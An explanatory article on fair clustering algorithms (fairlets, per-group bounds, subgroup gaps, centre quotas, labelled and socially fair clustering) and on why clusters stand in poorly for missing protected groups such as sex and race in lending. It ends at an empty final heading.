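# Fair clustering, and why clusters are a poor substitute for protected groups when groups overlap

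## Clusters, protected groups and fairness constraints

Clustering sorts records into groups, or clusters, so that similar records end up together. It works without a list of right answers, unlike prediction, where a model learns from past cases with recorded outcomes. Planners use clustering to decide where to put schools and fire stations, and advertisers use it to split a market into segments. It raises questions of fairness because a person's cluster can affect what that person is offered, and because some researchers hope to use clusters as a substitute when people's race or sex has not been recorded.

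A lender that scores loan applications with a model may want to know whether the model treats women and men, or people of different races, alike. In the United States, it often has no record of applicants' sex or race to check against. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars creditors from asking an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions such as mortgage monitoring and lenders' tests of their own compliance. How far the law requires lenders to consider unequal results is also disputed. In April 2026, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation and declared that the underlying statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others. That October,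 Rouzer (2026), writing for one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, announced a lawsuit against the change in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

If the lender still wants to check, it could cluster the applications using each applicant's income, debts and job history, then compare the model's decisions across clusters as if they were the missing groups. A hospital with no record of its patients' ethnicity might do the same with their charts.

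### How clustering works

Most research on fairness in clustering deals with methods built around centres. Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Clustering*, set the problem up like this: the analyst has a set of points and a distance d between any two of them, chooses at most k centres, and assigns each point j to a centre φ(j). There are three common objectives:

- **k-center** minimises the largest distance from any point to its centre, max_j d(j, φ(j)).
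- **k-median** minimises the sum of the distances, Σ_j d(j, φ(j)).
- **k-means** minimises the sum of the squared distances, Σ_j d(j, φ(j))².

The k-center objective depends only on the point farthest from its centre, while k-median counts every unit of distance equally, regardless of which point it belongs to. Squaring distances makes k-means more sensitive than k-median to a few distant points. Without further conditions, each point goes to its nearest centre.

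The usual k-means procedure assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. It can be done by hand for six loan applicants, each described by income in tens of thousands of dollars and years in the current job: A (1, 1), B (4, 1), C (1, 4), D (7, 6), E (9, 6), F (8, 9). In this example, k is 2 and the centres start at A and B, which is a poor choice.

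C is at squared distance 9 from A and 18 from B, so it joins A's cluster. D is at 61 from A and 34 from B, so it joins B's cluster, as do E and F. The centres then move to the means of these clusters. B is now at squared distance 11.25 from the other cluster's centre and 29.25 from its own, so it switches. After the centres move again, every point is in the cluster with the nearest centre.

| Step | Clusters | Centres | Sum of squared distances |
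|---|---|---|---|
| Assign | A, C / B, D, E, F | (1, 1) and (4, 1) | 173 |
| Move centres | A, C / B, D, E, F | (1, 2.5) and (7, 5.5) | 51.5 |
| Assign | A, B, C / D, E, F | (1, 2.5) and (7, 5.5) | 33.5 |
| Move centres | A, B, C / D, E, F | (2, 2) and (8, 7) | 20 |

Neither step can raise the cost, so the procedure always stops, though a different start can leave it at a worse answer.

There may be no single right set of clusters here. Dickerson and colleagues stress that clustering, unlike classification, has no well-defined ground truth. The clusters would have been different if k had been set to 3, or if the lender had recorded income in dollars, because income would then have far outweighed years in the job. This does little harm to someone exploring a dataset, but it is more of a worry if the clusters are supposed to stand for women and men, because then there is a right answer and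 the procedure isn't given it.

### Protected groups and two constraints on predictions

A protected group consists of people who share a sensitive attribute that law or ethics singles out. For US credit, the protected characteristics in federal regulations (eCFR) include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Deleting those columns from the data does not ensure fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because of redundant encodings, meaning that a model can work out the missing attribute from other features.

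Researchers therefore often place conditions on the predictions themselves. A supervised fairness constraint is a condition of this kind, which a developer imposes while training a predictor or adjusting it afterwards. Write A for the group (0 or 1), Ŷ for the decision (1 means approve) and Y for the true outcome (1 means the applicant would repay). Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

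Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalised odds requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 1, this compares true positive rates among applicants who would repay, and with y = 0, it compares false positive rates among applicants who would default.

Demographic parity and equalised odds can conflict. If 80 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men would repay a loan, a perfect predictor approves exactly those 140 people. It meets equalised odds because it approves everyone who would repay and no one who would default in either group, but it violates demographic parity because it approves 80% of the women and 60% of the men. To reach parity at 70%, the lender could reject ten women who would repay and approve ten men who would default. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity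 can therefore rule out even a perfectly accurate predictor. They also object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. The case for demographic parity is strongest when people distrust the recorded outcomes, because equalised odds relies on those outcomes being correct.

The two criteria also differ in the data they need. Demographic parity needs predictions and group membership. Equalised odds also needs true outcomes, which a lender has only for people it lent to, because it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues' method for adjusting a finished predictor uses group membership both to work out the adjustment and to apply it to each new applicant, so a lender without group data can do neither.

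### Two projects with one vocabulary

"Fairness" and "clustering" turn up together in two lines of research that have rather little to do with each other.

In fair clustering, the analyst knows everyone's group and wants clusters that do not divide people along group lines. Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018) began this work in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*. They colour each point red or blue according to its protected group, then look for the clustering that keeps points as close as possible to their centres while giving every cluster a sufficiently even mix of the two colours, which they call balance. They want balance because developers often use a person's cluster as a feature in a later model, and an all-red cluster would carry group membership into that model. To meet the balance condition, some points must go to a centre that is not their nearest.

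In substitution, the analyst does not know the protected groups and uses clusters wherever a fairness method calls for those groups. An early example is *Fair class balancing enhancing model fairness without observing sensitive attributes* (Yan, Kao and Ferrara, 2020). *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for incomplete demographic data, describes the method as treating clusters as proxy demographic labels, then duplicating or synthesising examples until the clusters have similar weight in the training data. Wang and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees the clusters reflect the groups anyone cares about.

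It would be natural to suppose that progress on fair clustering helps with substitution. Mostly it doesn't, because fair clustering tries to remove exactly what substitution needs. Zhang (2024), in *From Discrete to Continuous*, makes this precise with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For a cluster C and a group G it is

I(C; G) = Σ p(C = k, G = g) · log [ p(C = k, G = g) / ( p(C = k) · p(G = g) ) ]

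summed over all clusters k and groups g. Zhang takes four fairness criteria from earlier clustering methods and shows that a clustering which fully meets any of them has I(C; G) = 0. This is the same independence condition as demographic parity, with the cluster in place of the decision. At zero, knowing a person's cluster does not improve a guess about that person's group at all.

Suppose B and E in the earlier example of six applicants are women and the rest are men. Each cluster is one third female, as is the whole set, so the mutual information between cluster and gender is zero and fair clustering has nothing to fix. If the lender approves all four men and refuses both women, two of the three people in each cluster get a loan. The approval rate is 67% in both clusters, so the model passes a check of demographic parity across clusters, although it has approved every man and no woman.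 If A, B and C were the women instead, the clusters would coincide with the groups and the same check would catch any gap between men and women, but this would be the worst possible case for fair clustering.

Fair clusters do not guarantee much about later predictions either. *A Notion of Individual Fairness for Clustering (2020)* argues that when clusters feed into another task, fairness should be judged at the end of the pipeline and the clustering adjusted accordingly. Fair clustering can also reduce accuracy. Analysts sometimes fit a simple model to each cluster, assuming its members are alike. Dickerson and colleagues construct an example in which these models make no errors on ordinary clusters, but do make errors when each cluster must contain equal numbers from two groups, because that rule puts dissimilar people together. The example is artificial, so it does not show how often this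 happens in practice.

### Feature overlap and membership overlap

Plain k-means, with no fairness constraint, split the six applicants into two evenly mixed clusters because each woman's income and job history resembled those of the men around her. This is an example of feature overlap, where members of different groups have similar recorded features, so the features do not reveal the group. Changing k would not help the lender much, because the data contain little information about gender.

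Some datasets reveal more about protected groups. *Proxy Fairness* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2018) removed sex and race from the inputs of a model trained on Adult, a standard benchmark of census records, and pointed out that a marital-status column with the entries "husband" and "wife" still revealed the sex of many married people. Redundant encodings like this one make deleting the protected column insufficient, but they also might allow clusters to substitute for protected groups. The substitution may still fail because clustering groups people by all their features together, and one revealing column among many may have little influence on the cluster boundaries.

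Overlapping membership is a separate problem that better features do not solve. A person can belong to several protected groups at once, as a woman from a racial minority does. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use this case in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* to show how a lender can look fair by sex and by race and still treat minority women worse. In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants from each combination of sex and race, and approves 40 minority women, 60 minority men, 60 majority women and 40 majority men. The approval rate is 50% for women, for men, for the minority and for the majority, but only 40% for minority women.

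*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) distinguishes independent groups, which are defined by one attribute at a time, from intersectional groups, which are defined by every combination of attributes. M two-valued attributes give 2M independent groups and 2^M intersectional ones, so ten attributes give 20 independent groups and 1,024 intersectional groups, many of them tiny or empty in any real dataset. An ordinary clustering puts each person in exactly one cluster. With enough clusters, it could in principle reproduce the intersectional groups if the data happened to separate along those lines. But a two-cluster split that matched sex perfectly would carry no information about race if the racial mix were the same for both sexes.

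The same difficulty affects the choice between a pooled model, trained on and applied to everyone, and a group-specific model, trained for or adjusted to one group. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm (2025)* describes research on the idea that each group should prefer its own model. This covers both rationality (the group's own model is at least as accurate for it as the pooled one) and envy-freeness (at least as accurate for it as any other group's). But a minority woman belongs to more than one group, so more than one model could count as hers.

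## Definitions based on who is in each cluster

In most research on fair clustering, fairness is defined by the mix of groups in each cluster. The definitions differ mainly in what they measure and in how well they work for people who belong to several groups.

### Balance and fairlets

Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues' original definition covers two groups, red and blue. If a cluster has r red members and b blue ones, its balance is

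balance = min(r/b, b/r)

Balance ranges from 0, for a cluster of one colour, to 1, for a cluster with equal numbers of each colour. The balance of a clustering is that of its least balanced cluster, and it can't exceed the balance of the whole dataset. With 60 red people and 40 blue ones, the highest possible balance is 40/60, or about 0.67. The analyst picks a target t and looks for the clustering with the lowest objective value among those whose balance is at least t.

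Chierichetti and colleagues solve this by first building small balanced sets, which they call fairlets, and then clustering the sets. For perfect balance under k-median, the steps are:

1. Match every red point with a blue point, so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. Each pair is a fairlet.
2. Choose one point in each pair to represent it.
3. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the representatives.
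4. Put both members of each pair in the cluster that their representative joined.

Every cluster then consists of red-blue pairs, so it has equal numbers of each colour whatever the result of the third step. For k-center, the first step minimises the longest distance between partners instead of the total distance. For a looser target of 1/t', where t' is a whole number, each fairlet has one point of one colour and up to t' points of the other.

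In any perfectly balanced clustering, the members of each cluster can pair off red with blue, and the distance between two partners is at most the sum of their distances to the centre. The smallest total distance between partners in any matching is therefore no more than the total distance to the centres in the best balanced k-median clustering. The ordinary algorithm in the third step adds its own error. Using the best k-median algorithm available at the time, Chierichetti and colleagues put the final total distance at no more than 2 + √3 + ε times that of the best balanced clustering, or about 3.73 times, where ε can be made arbitrarily small. Their factor for k-center is 3.

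Looser targets are harder to handle. Finding the best fairlets is NP-hard once t' reaches 3, which means no fast algorithm is known and most researchers believe none exists. Chierichetti and colleagues use a network-flow calculation to find reasonably good fairlets instead, and their approximation factors become 4 for k-center and t' + 1 + √3 + ε for k-median. The k-median guarantee gets worse as the target loosens, even though loosening the target can't make the best clustering worse.

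### What balance costs

These factors compare an algorithm's answer with the best fair clustering. They don't show how much more a fair clustering costs than an ordinary one. That is the price of fairness: the cost of the best clustering that meets the condition, divided by the cost of the best clustering without it. (Chierichetti and colleagues word the ratio the other way up.)

Suppose there are red points at 0 and 1 on a line and blue points at 10 and 11, and the analyst wants two clusters with centres chosen from the points. Without a balance condition, the best clusters are {0, 1} and {10, 11}. Each has one point at distance 1 from its centre, so the k-median cost is 2. With perfect balance, each cluster needs one red point and one blue point:

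| Clusters | Balance | k-median cost |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {10, 11} | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| {0, 10} and {1, 11} | 1 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| {0, 11} and {1, 10} | 1 | 11 + 9 = 20 |

The price of fairness is 20/2 = 10. It has no upper limit, because moving the blue points farther away raises the balanced cost but leaves the cost without the balance requirement at 2. Putting all four points in a single cluster centred on 1 also gives a cost of 20, so under perfect balance the second cluster doesn't lower the cost. Critics have objected that balance can reduce people's welfare in this way. Balance also doesn't account for which group bears the extra distance, which socially fair clustering addresses.

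Real data are usually less extreme. Chierichetti and colleagues tested their method on samples from three public datasets: 1,000 hospital records of diabetes patients and 600 US census records, both coloured by gender, and 1,000 calls from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, coloured by whether the customer was married. They ran k-center and k-median on each and required a balance of at least 0.5. In four of the six cases, the balance of ordinary clustering fell to 0 as the number of clusters grew, and ordinary k-median on the bank data had three single-colour clusters from k = 12 onwards.

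This is weaker evidence that clusters follow group lines than it may seem, because balance depends only on the worst cluster. When only 1,000 people are split into many clusters, a cluster of two or three unusual customers can easily be all married by chance.

The fair clusterings kept their balance as k grew, but had a higher clustering cost. In all six cases, this cost levelled off near the cost of the fairlets. Adding clusters can bring the representatives closer to their centres, but it does not change the distance between partners, which the first step fixed.

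### Matching and clustering together

That weakness has led to a newer method. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Clustering via Alignment*, choose the partners and the centres together. Their starting point is an identity for k-means. If x and y are partners in a cluster with centre μ, their average squared distance to the centre is

½(‖x − μ‖² + ‖y − μ‖²) = ‖x − y‖²/4 + ‖(x + y)/2 − μ‖²

The first term on the right grows with the distance between the two people in a pair, and the second grows with the distance from their midpoint to the centre. A fairlet algorithm minimises the distance between partners before finding centres, so it can produce pairs whose midpoints are scattered. The alignment algorithm alternates between finding the best matching for the current centres, using both terms, and finding better centres for the midpoints, until the centres stop moving. If one group is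 larger than the other, it splits each person's weight among several partners.

Kim and colleagues compared this with several earlier algorithms, including a faster fairlet method from 2019. They used 10 clusters for the Adult and Bank datasets and 20 for Census. The costs below are average squared distances, with balance in brackets:

| Dataset and groups | Highest possible balance | Ordinary k-means | Fairlets | Alignment |
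|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.494 | 0.295 (0.223) | 0.534 (0.489) | 0.328 (0.493) |
| Bank, marital status | 0.649 | 0.208 (0.325) | 0.410 (0.632) | 0.264 (0.645) |
| Census, gender | 0.969 | 0.403 (0.024) | 1.015 (0.937) | 0.477 (0.962) |

Dividing by the ordinary cost gives an estimated price of fairness of 1.11, 1.27 and 1.18 for alignment, against 1.8, 2.0 and 2.5 for fairlets. The estimates are rough because none of the algorithms is certain to find the lowest-cost clustering. So a good part of the apparent price of fairness came from the fairlet algorithm. Alignment improved less on its best rival, a method that keeps the ordinary centres and reassigns people among them, which had costs of 0.340, 0.307 and 0.537 with nearly the same balance.

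The matching step is slow on large datasets because its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of people. To shorten it, Kim and colleagues split the data at random into batches of 1,024 and match within each batch.

### Upper and lower bounds for each group

Chierichetti and colleagues left open how to define balance for more than two groups. Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, replace it with limits on each group's share of each cluster. For group i and any cluster C, the condition is

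β_i ≤ (members of group i in C) / (all members of C) ≤ α_i

The upper bound α_i stops group i from dominating a cluster, and the lower bound β_i stops it from nearly disappearing. Some later work swaps the two letters, so α may be the lower bound in another paper's formulas. With two separate groups, requiring a balance of at least 0.5 is the same as setting β to 1/3 and α to 2/3 for both.

The bounds can differ from group to group. In their experiments, Bera and colleagues mostly let each group's share of a cluster fall as low as 80% of its share of the dataset, or rise as high as its share of the dataset divided by 0.8. A group that makes up 40% of the data would have to make up between 32% and 50% of every cluster. More importantly, the groups can overlap, so an older Black woman counts towards the bounds for her age band, her race and her sex.

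The algorithm runs ordinary clustering, keeps the centres, and then reassigns people among them so that the bounds hold. It may seem risky to keep centres that took no account of fairness, but there is a limit to the damage. Take the best fair clustering and move each of its clusters, whole, to the nearest of the ordinary centres. If several clusters land on one centre, the merged cluster still meets the bounds, because each group's share in it is a weighted average of shares that already met them. No one ends up farther away than twice the distance to their centre in the best fair clustering plus the distance to their ordinary centre. If the ordinary algorithm is within a factor ρ of the best ordinary clustering, some fair reassignment is therefore within ρ + 2 of the best fair clustering. (For k-means, the factor applies to the square root of the cost.)

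Finding that reassignment is the hard part, because even deciding whether any reassignment meets the bounds exactly is NP-hard. Bera and colleagues first solve an easier version, a linear program in which a person can be, say, 30% in one cluster and 70% in another. They then round the fractions so that each person is in one cluster, which can push a group slightly past its bounds.

The excess is at most 4Δ + 3 people, where Δ is the largest number of groups that any one person belongs to. Rounding can change a cluster's size by a little over 2Δ + 1 people, and its number of members from a given group by about the same amount. The change in size matters because the bounds are shares of the cluster's size. These two errors and the rounding to whole numbers add up to 4Δ + 3.

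If the groups are defined by sex and race, Δ is 2 and the excess can reach 11 people. In a cluster of 1,000 with an upper bound of 50%, a group could have up to 511 members instead of 500, which hardly matters. In a cluster of 20, the guarantee is useless because it allows all 20 people to come from one group. Adding minority women as a separate group would raise Δ to 3 and the possible excess to 15. If no one belongs to more than one group, a different rounding method reduces the possible excess to 3.

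In practice the excess was much smaller. Bera and colleagues used two protected attributes on each of three datasets, with 2 to 10 clusters and a range of bounds, and the largest excess was 3.02 people. Ordinary k-means missed the 80% bounds by up to 22 people on the bank data, 192 on Taiwanese credit-card data and 773 on the census data.

They also report a cost at most 15% above the optimum, a figure that covers two comparisons. On the full datasets, the fair clustering had a cost at most 15% higher than ordinary k-means for up to 10 clusters, and at most 6% higher on the credit-card data. They compared it with the optimum only on samples of 600 to 1,000 people with a single protected attribute, because a lower bound on the cost of the best fair clustering took too long to compute for anything larger. The second comparison therefore provides little evidence about overlapping groups, though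 the first suggests that including them need not raise the cost much.

Bera and colleagues also compared their method's k-median cost with that of the fairlet method, using 20 clusters and a required balance of 0.5. Their method's cost was 243,000 on the bank sample, against 555,000 for the fairlet method, and 4.24 million on the census sample, against 36.5 million. Part of this advantage may come from their method's tolerance for small violations. The census sample had 600 people, so the average cluster had only 30, and an excess of two or three people is noticeable in a cluster of that size.

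Their experiments show why it matters to count people in several groups. With four clusters on the census data, bounds on sex alone left a poor mix of races, although bounds on race alone also gave a fair mix of the sexes. On the bank data, bounds on marital status alone left a poor mix of customers with and without a credit default. Imposing both sets of bounds fixed this, often with a clustering objective only slightly higher than with one set.

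### Pairwise fairness

Pairwise fairness also extends balance to many groups, by comparing them two at a time. No group in a cluster may be more than t times as large as any other group in that cluster. For two separate groups, this is the same as a balance of at least 1/t.

The condition compares groups with each other and ignores their shares of the dataset, so it works poorly when one group is very small. If three groups make up 70%, 28% and 2% of the data, t has to be at least 35, because the largest group is 35 times the size of the smallest and some cluster must be at least that uneven. At t = 35, the condition barely limits how unevenly the first two groups are mixed. Setting separate bounds for each group avoids this problem.

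Overlapping groups cause a more serious problem. For n people, approximating pairwise fair k-median within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for any ε above 0, even with only two clusters. With 10,000 people and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 4,000, so a fast algorithm cannot guarantee a cost within even 4,000 times the lowest possible. When groups overlap, moving one person changes several ratios at once, so a move that repairs one ratio can break another. Bera and colleagues avoid a similar difficulty with their bounds by allowing small violations.

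### Subgroups and whole groups

Limiting the share of each sex and each race in every cluster does not guarantee that minority women are spread fairly across clusters. Lee and colleagues' COVA-FC algorithm treats every combination of attributes as a group and can handle the many tiny groups that result.

They measure unfairness with a gap. Let p_k be the share of all people who are in cluster k, p_(k|s) the share of subgroup s who are in cluster k, and π_s the subgroup's share of the dataset. The gap for subgroup s is

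gap(s) = π_s · Σ_k |p_k − p_(k|s)|

and the gap for the whole clustering is the largest of these. The weight π_s stops tiny subgroups from taking over. A subgroup of one person is always entirely in one cluster, so with two equal clusters its unweighted gap is 1 whatever the algorithm does.

Minimising this gap directly is slow because moving one person changes the proportions for everyone else. Lee and colleagues give each cluster a score from −1 to 1 and prove that the gap equals the largest possible covariance between membership of a subgroup and the score of a person's cluster. COVA-FC looks for the scores and the subgroup that make this covariance largest, then holds them fixed while it updates the clusters. Because a covariance is a sum with one term per person, it can update everyone's cluster separately and in parallel. It repeats these two steps, weighing the gap against the k-means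 cost.

This makes COVA-FC fast. On a Dutch census dataset of 60,420 people with four subgroups, it took 30 seconds, compared with 64 seconds for Bera and colleagues' algorithm and 226 seconds for the alignment algorithm. On 1.66 million US census records with 16 subgroups, it ran 3.2 times as fast as the next fastest algorithm, VFC.

It also reached smaller gaps than VFC, but its clustering cost was higher. On Adult, its smallest gap was 0.0002 and its clustering cost was 0.50, compared with 0.0158 and 0.47 for VFC. On a dataset of 1,994 US communities with 18 attributes, its smallest gap was 0.0056, compared with 0.0171 for VFC, but its clustering cost was almost 50% higher (0.86 compared with 0.58). That dataset has 1,180 different combinations of attributes, so most subgroups contain only one or two communities.

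A clustering can be fair to every subgroup but unfair to the larger groups that they make up. Lee and colleagues give an example with eight two-valued attributes and 256 people, one for each combination. The 128 people with a 0 for the first attribute are in cluster 1, and everyone else is in cluster 2. Each subgroup is a single person, so its gap is only 1/256. But the first attribute determines everyone's cluster, and the gap for the 128 people who share a 0 is 1/2.

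The weighting by size causes this. If every subgroup were spread across the clusters in exactly the overall proportions, every larger group would be too, because a group's distribution is the average of its subgroups' distributions. When the gaps are small but not zero, they can all be in the same direction and add up. For example, 128 gaps of 1/256 add up to 1/2. Adding more attributes to this construction shrinks the subgroup gap towards zero but leaves the group gap at 1/2.

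The same thing can happen with real data. On the communities dataset, a version of COVA-FC whose penalty covered only subgroups left much larger gaps for single attributes and pairs of attributes than a version whose penalty also covered those groups. The second version did slightly worse on subgroups. So an analyst who cares about women, minorities and minority women has to make the algorithm account for all three. Subgroup constraints on predictors raise similar difficulties.

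### Quotas on cluster centres

A cluster's centre is often a real member who represents the rest, like a delegate chosen from a group of voters. Some researchers therefore set quotas for the centres, such as at least two women out of five.

Quotas on centres do not ensure that the clusters are mixed. In the example with red points at 0 and 1 and blue points at 10 and 11, a quota of one red centre and one blue centre allows the clusters {0, 1} and {10, 11} at a cost of 2. The price of fairness is 1, but each cluster contains only one colour. Bounds on membership do not ensure a fair set of centres either, since every centre in a well-mixed clustering could be a man.

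*Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means* (Hennes and Hillebrand, 2026) imposes both conditions. Its algorithm finds a set of centres that meets the quotas and, separately, a fractional clustering that meets the bounds on membership but ignores the quotas. It then reassigns people from the fractional clustering to the quota centres, leaving no centre with an empty cluster, and rounds the result so that each person is in one cluster.

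The objective value is at most 4 times the best possible for k-center, 10.081 times for k-median and about 325 times for k-means, and a group can exceed its bounds by at most two people. The best earlier factor for k-center was 8, and no fast algorithm had a constant factor for the other two objectives. A factor of 325 is too large to be a useful guarantee in practice. Most of it comes from the step that picks the centres, where the best known algorithm for k-means has a factor of 256, so a better algorithm for that step would reduce the total. The 325 is a worst case, and typical results may be far better.

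All of this assumes that each person belongs to one group. Hennes and Hillebrand note that if groups overlap, no fast algorithm can approximate the best clustering with centre quotas to within any factor, unless P = NP (meaning that NP-hard problems have fast solutions). Membership bounds can still be used when groups overlap if the analyst accepts a few people too many. Centre quotas leave much less slack, because there may be only five centres, in which case one person too many is a fifth of the total.

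### Parity across outcomes

A decision-maker may not need every cluster to be balanced. Suppose an employer sorts job applicants into 20 clusters, inspects the centre of each, and decides to interview everyone in eight clusters and reject the rest. Applicants care whether they get an interview, so it makes little difference if one of the eight clusters is mostly men and another mostly women, provided that the eight together have a fair mix.

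*Fair Labeled Clustering* (Esmaeili and Dickerson, 2022) builds a definition on this idea. Each centre has a label, such as "interview" or "reject", and the bounds apply to each group's share of all the people with a given label. In the four-point example, if both clusters lead to the same offer, the segregated clusters are acceptable and the cost stays at 2. If one cluster gets a better offer and each offer must go to equal numbers of reds and blues, the cost returns to 20.

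The best assignment is also easier to compute under the looser condition. With fixed centres and a bound on every cluster, finding it is NP-hard. If the centres already have their labels and there are only a few labels, Esmaeili and Dickerson's algorithm finds it in polynomial time. The algorithm tries every way of dividing the total number of people among the labels, and for each one solves a network-flow problem to find the assignment that minimises the clustering objective.

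There is a faster method for two labels when each must have exactly the same mix of groups as the population. The algorithm first assigns everyone to their nearest "reject" centre and calculates how much the clustering objective would fall if each person moved to their nearest "interview" centre. It then moves people in the smallest batches that keep the mix right, choosing the people in each group whose moves would lower the objective most. If three groups make up a third, a half and a sixth of the population, each batch has two people from the first, three from the second and one from the third. The algorithm stops when another batch would not lower the objective, subject to any limits on how many people each label can have. If the decision-maker can also choose which centres get which labels, the general problem becomes NP-hard again.

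Esmaeili and Dickerson tested the method on the 32,561 people in Adult, with race as the protected attribute. They labelled a centre positive if its capital gain was at least 1,100, to simulate choosing whom to show advertisements for expensive goods. The method's price of fairness was as low as 1.0059, while Bera and colleagues' algorithm, which bounds every cluster, had a price as high as 1.7. These figures are the best result for one method and the worst for the other, across different numbers of clusters, so they overstate the typical difference. The labelled method also had a lower price of fairness on the credit-card data, but the difference was smaller. It processed 500,000 census records in under 90 seconds, compared with about 30 minutes for the per-cluster algorithm.

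Parity across outcomes is close to demographic parity for a predictor, with a cluster's label in place of the prediction. It protects people only as long as the labels stay the same. If the employer later reuses the clusters to set starting salaries, the mostly male and mostly female clusters may get different offers despite the earlier parity in interviews.

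## Definitions based on how well people are represented

A cluster's mix of groups doesn't show how well its centre represents the people in it. *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations* (Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian, 2020) illustrates this with electoral districts. If every district has the same mix of party supporters as the whole region, the districts are perfectly balanced, but the majority party can win all of them. The paper's other example is polling stations, where voters care about the journey and the wait rather than about who else votes there. Several definitions of fairness therefore measure the distance from people to their centre, to the rest of their cluster, or to the cluster's boundary.

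### Socially fair clustering

Socially fair clustering looks at each group's average cost and makes the highest of these averages as low as possible. Abbasi and colleagues proposed it in 2020, as did Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*. For groups A_1 to A_m, the k-means version chooses the set of centres C that minimises

max_g (1/|A_g|) · Σ_(x in A_g) d(x, C)²

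where d(x, C) is the distance from person x to the nearest centre.

Suppose 90 people from one group are at 0 on a line, 10 people from another group are at 10, and there is one centre. Ordinary k-means puts the centre at the mean, which is 1. The socially fair centre is 5, because moving it either way would raise one group's average squared distance from the centre above 25.

| Centre | Cost for the 90 | Cost for the 10 | Average over everyone |
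|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The cluster's balance is 1/9 in both cases, so a balance condition gives no reason to prefer either centre. Social fairness makes 90 people worse off here so that 10 can be better off. But requiring only equal costs would be worse, because on a map, a centre a thousand miles to one side could be equally far from both groups. The definition therefore minimises the highest cost instead of the gap between costs.

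Ghadiri and colleagues' algorithm, Fair-Lloyd, changes only one step of ordinary k-means. It still assigns people to the nearest centre, but it moves the centres differently. A group's cost in a cluster depends on how spread out its members are and on how far their mean is from the centre. With two groups, the fair centre of each cluster must therefore lie on the line between the two groups' means in that cluster. Its distance from the first group's mean is

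x_i = (1 − γ) · b_i · l_i / (γ · a_i + (1 − γ) · b_i)

where l_i is the distance between the two means in cluster i, and a_i and b_i are the shares of each group who are in that cluster. The same number γ, between 0 and 1, applies to every cluster. Lowering it slides all the centres towards the second group, so the first group's cost rises and the second group's falls. The algorithm searches for the γ at which the two costs are equal. In the example, γ is ½ and the centre is 5.

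Ghadiri and colleagues tested this on Adult, on 13,232 photographs of celebrities, and on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. Ordinary k-means gave women an average cost up to 15% higher than men's on Adult and up to 11% higher on the photographs. On the credit data, less educated customers had an average cost up to 12% higher than more educated customers. The gaps between races on Adult were much larger. Asian and Pacific Islander people had up to four times the average cost of white people. With two groups, Fair-Lloyd made the groups' average costs equal on Adult and the credit data and brought them within 1% of each other on the photographs. It raised the overall k-means cost by at most 4.1%, far less than in the invented example, presumably because the groups' means within each cluster were much closer together.

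With any number of groups, the analyst can also simply weight each person by one divided by the size of their group, then run an ordinary algorithm. The objective is then the sum of the groups' average costs, which is at least the highest average and at most m times as large. A solution within a factor c of the optimum for this sum is therefore within a factor cm of the socially fair optimum. Makarychev and Vakilian (2021), in *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering*, reduced the dependence on m to roughly log m / log log m. They point out that, under a standard assumption, an earlier hardness result by other researchers rules out a fast algorithm that does much better. *Constant-Factor Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair k-Clustering* (2022) improves the guarantee further by allowing m extra centres.

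The definition allows groups to overlap, so an analyst can include women, minorities and minority women. It also avoids a problem with Lee and colleagues' weighted gap, where a clustering could be fair to every subgroup but unfair to the larger groups. If no subgroup has an average cost above some limit, no larger group made up of those subgroups does either, because its cost is an average of theirs. But very small subgroups can dominate the objective. If every subgroup is a single person, the objective depends only on the person farthest from their centre, as in k-center.

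### Absolute and relative costs

Members of one group may be farther from their centre on average simply because the group is more spread out. Suppose half of group A are at −1 and half at 1, while half of group B are at 0 and half at 20. If each group had its own centre, the average squared distance to it would be 1 for A and 100 for B. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish two ways to choose centres that the groups share. One compares the groups' averages directly, and the other first divides each group's average by the lowest it could have with centres of its own.

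| What the analyst minimises | Centre | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cost | 9.95 | 100 | 100 |
| Highest ratio to the group's own best | 0.91 | 1.83 | 183 |

With the absolute measure, A's cost is 100 times its best. With the relative measure, each group's cost is 1.83 times its best, but B's cost is still 100 times A's. When the groups' best costs differ, no clustering with nonzero costs can equalise both measures, because dividing equal costs by different numbers gives different ratios.

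Abbasi and colleagues compare this with the conflict between demographic parity and criteria that take true outcomes into account. For polling stations, the absolute measure seems easier to defend, because a long journey is a burden no matter how scattered the voter's group is. The relative measure is also harder to compute, because finding each group's best cost is itself a hard clustering problem.

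### Fairness within each cluster

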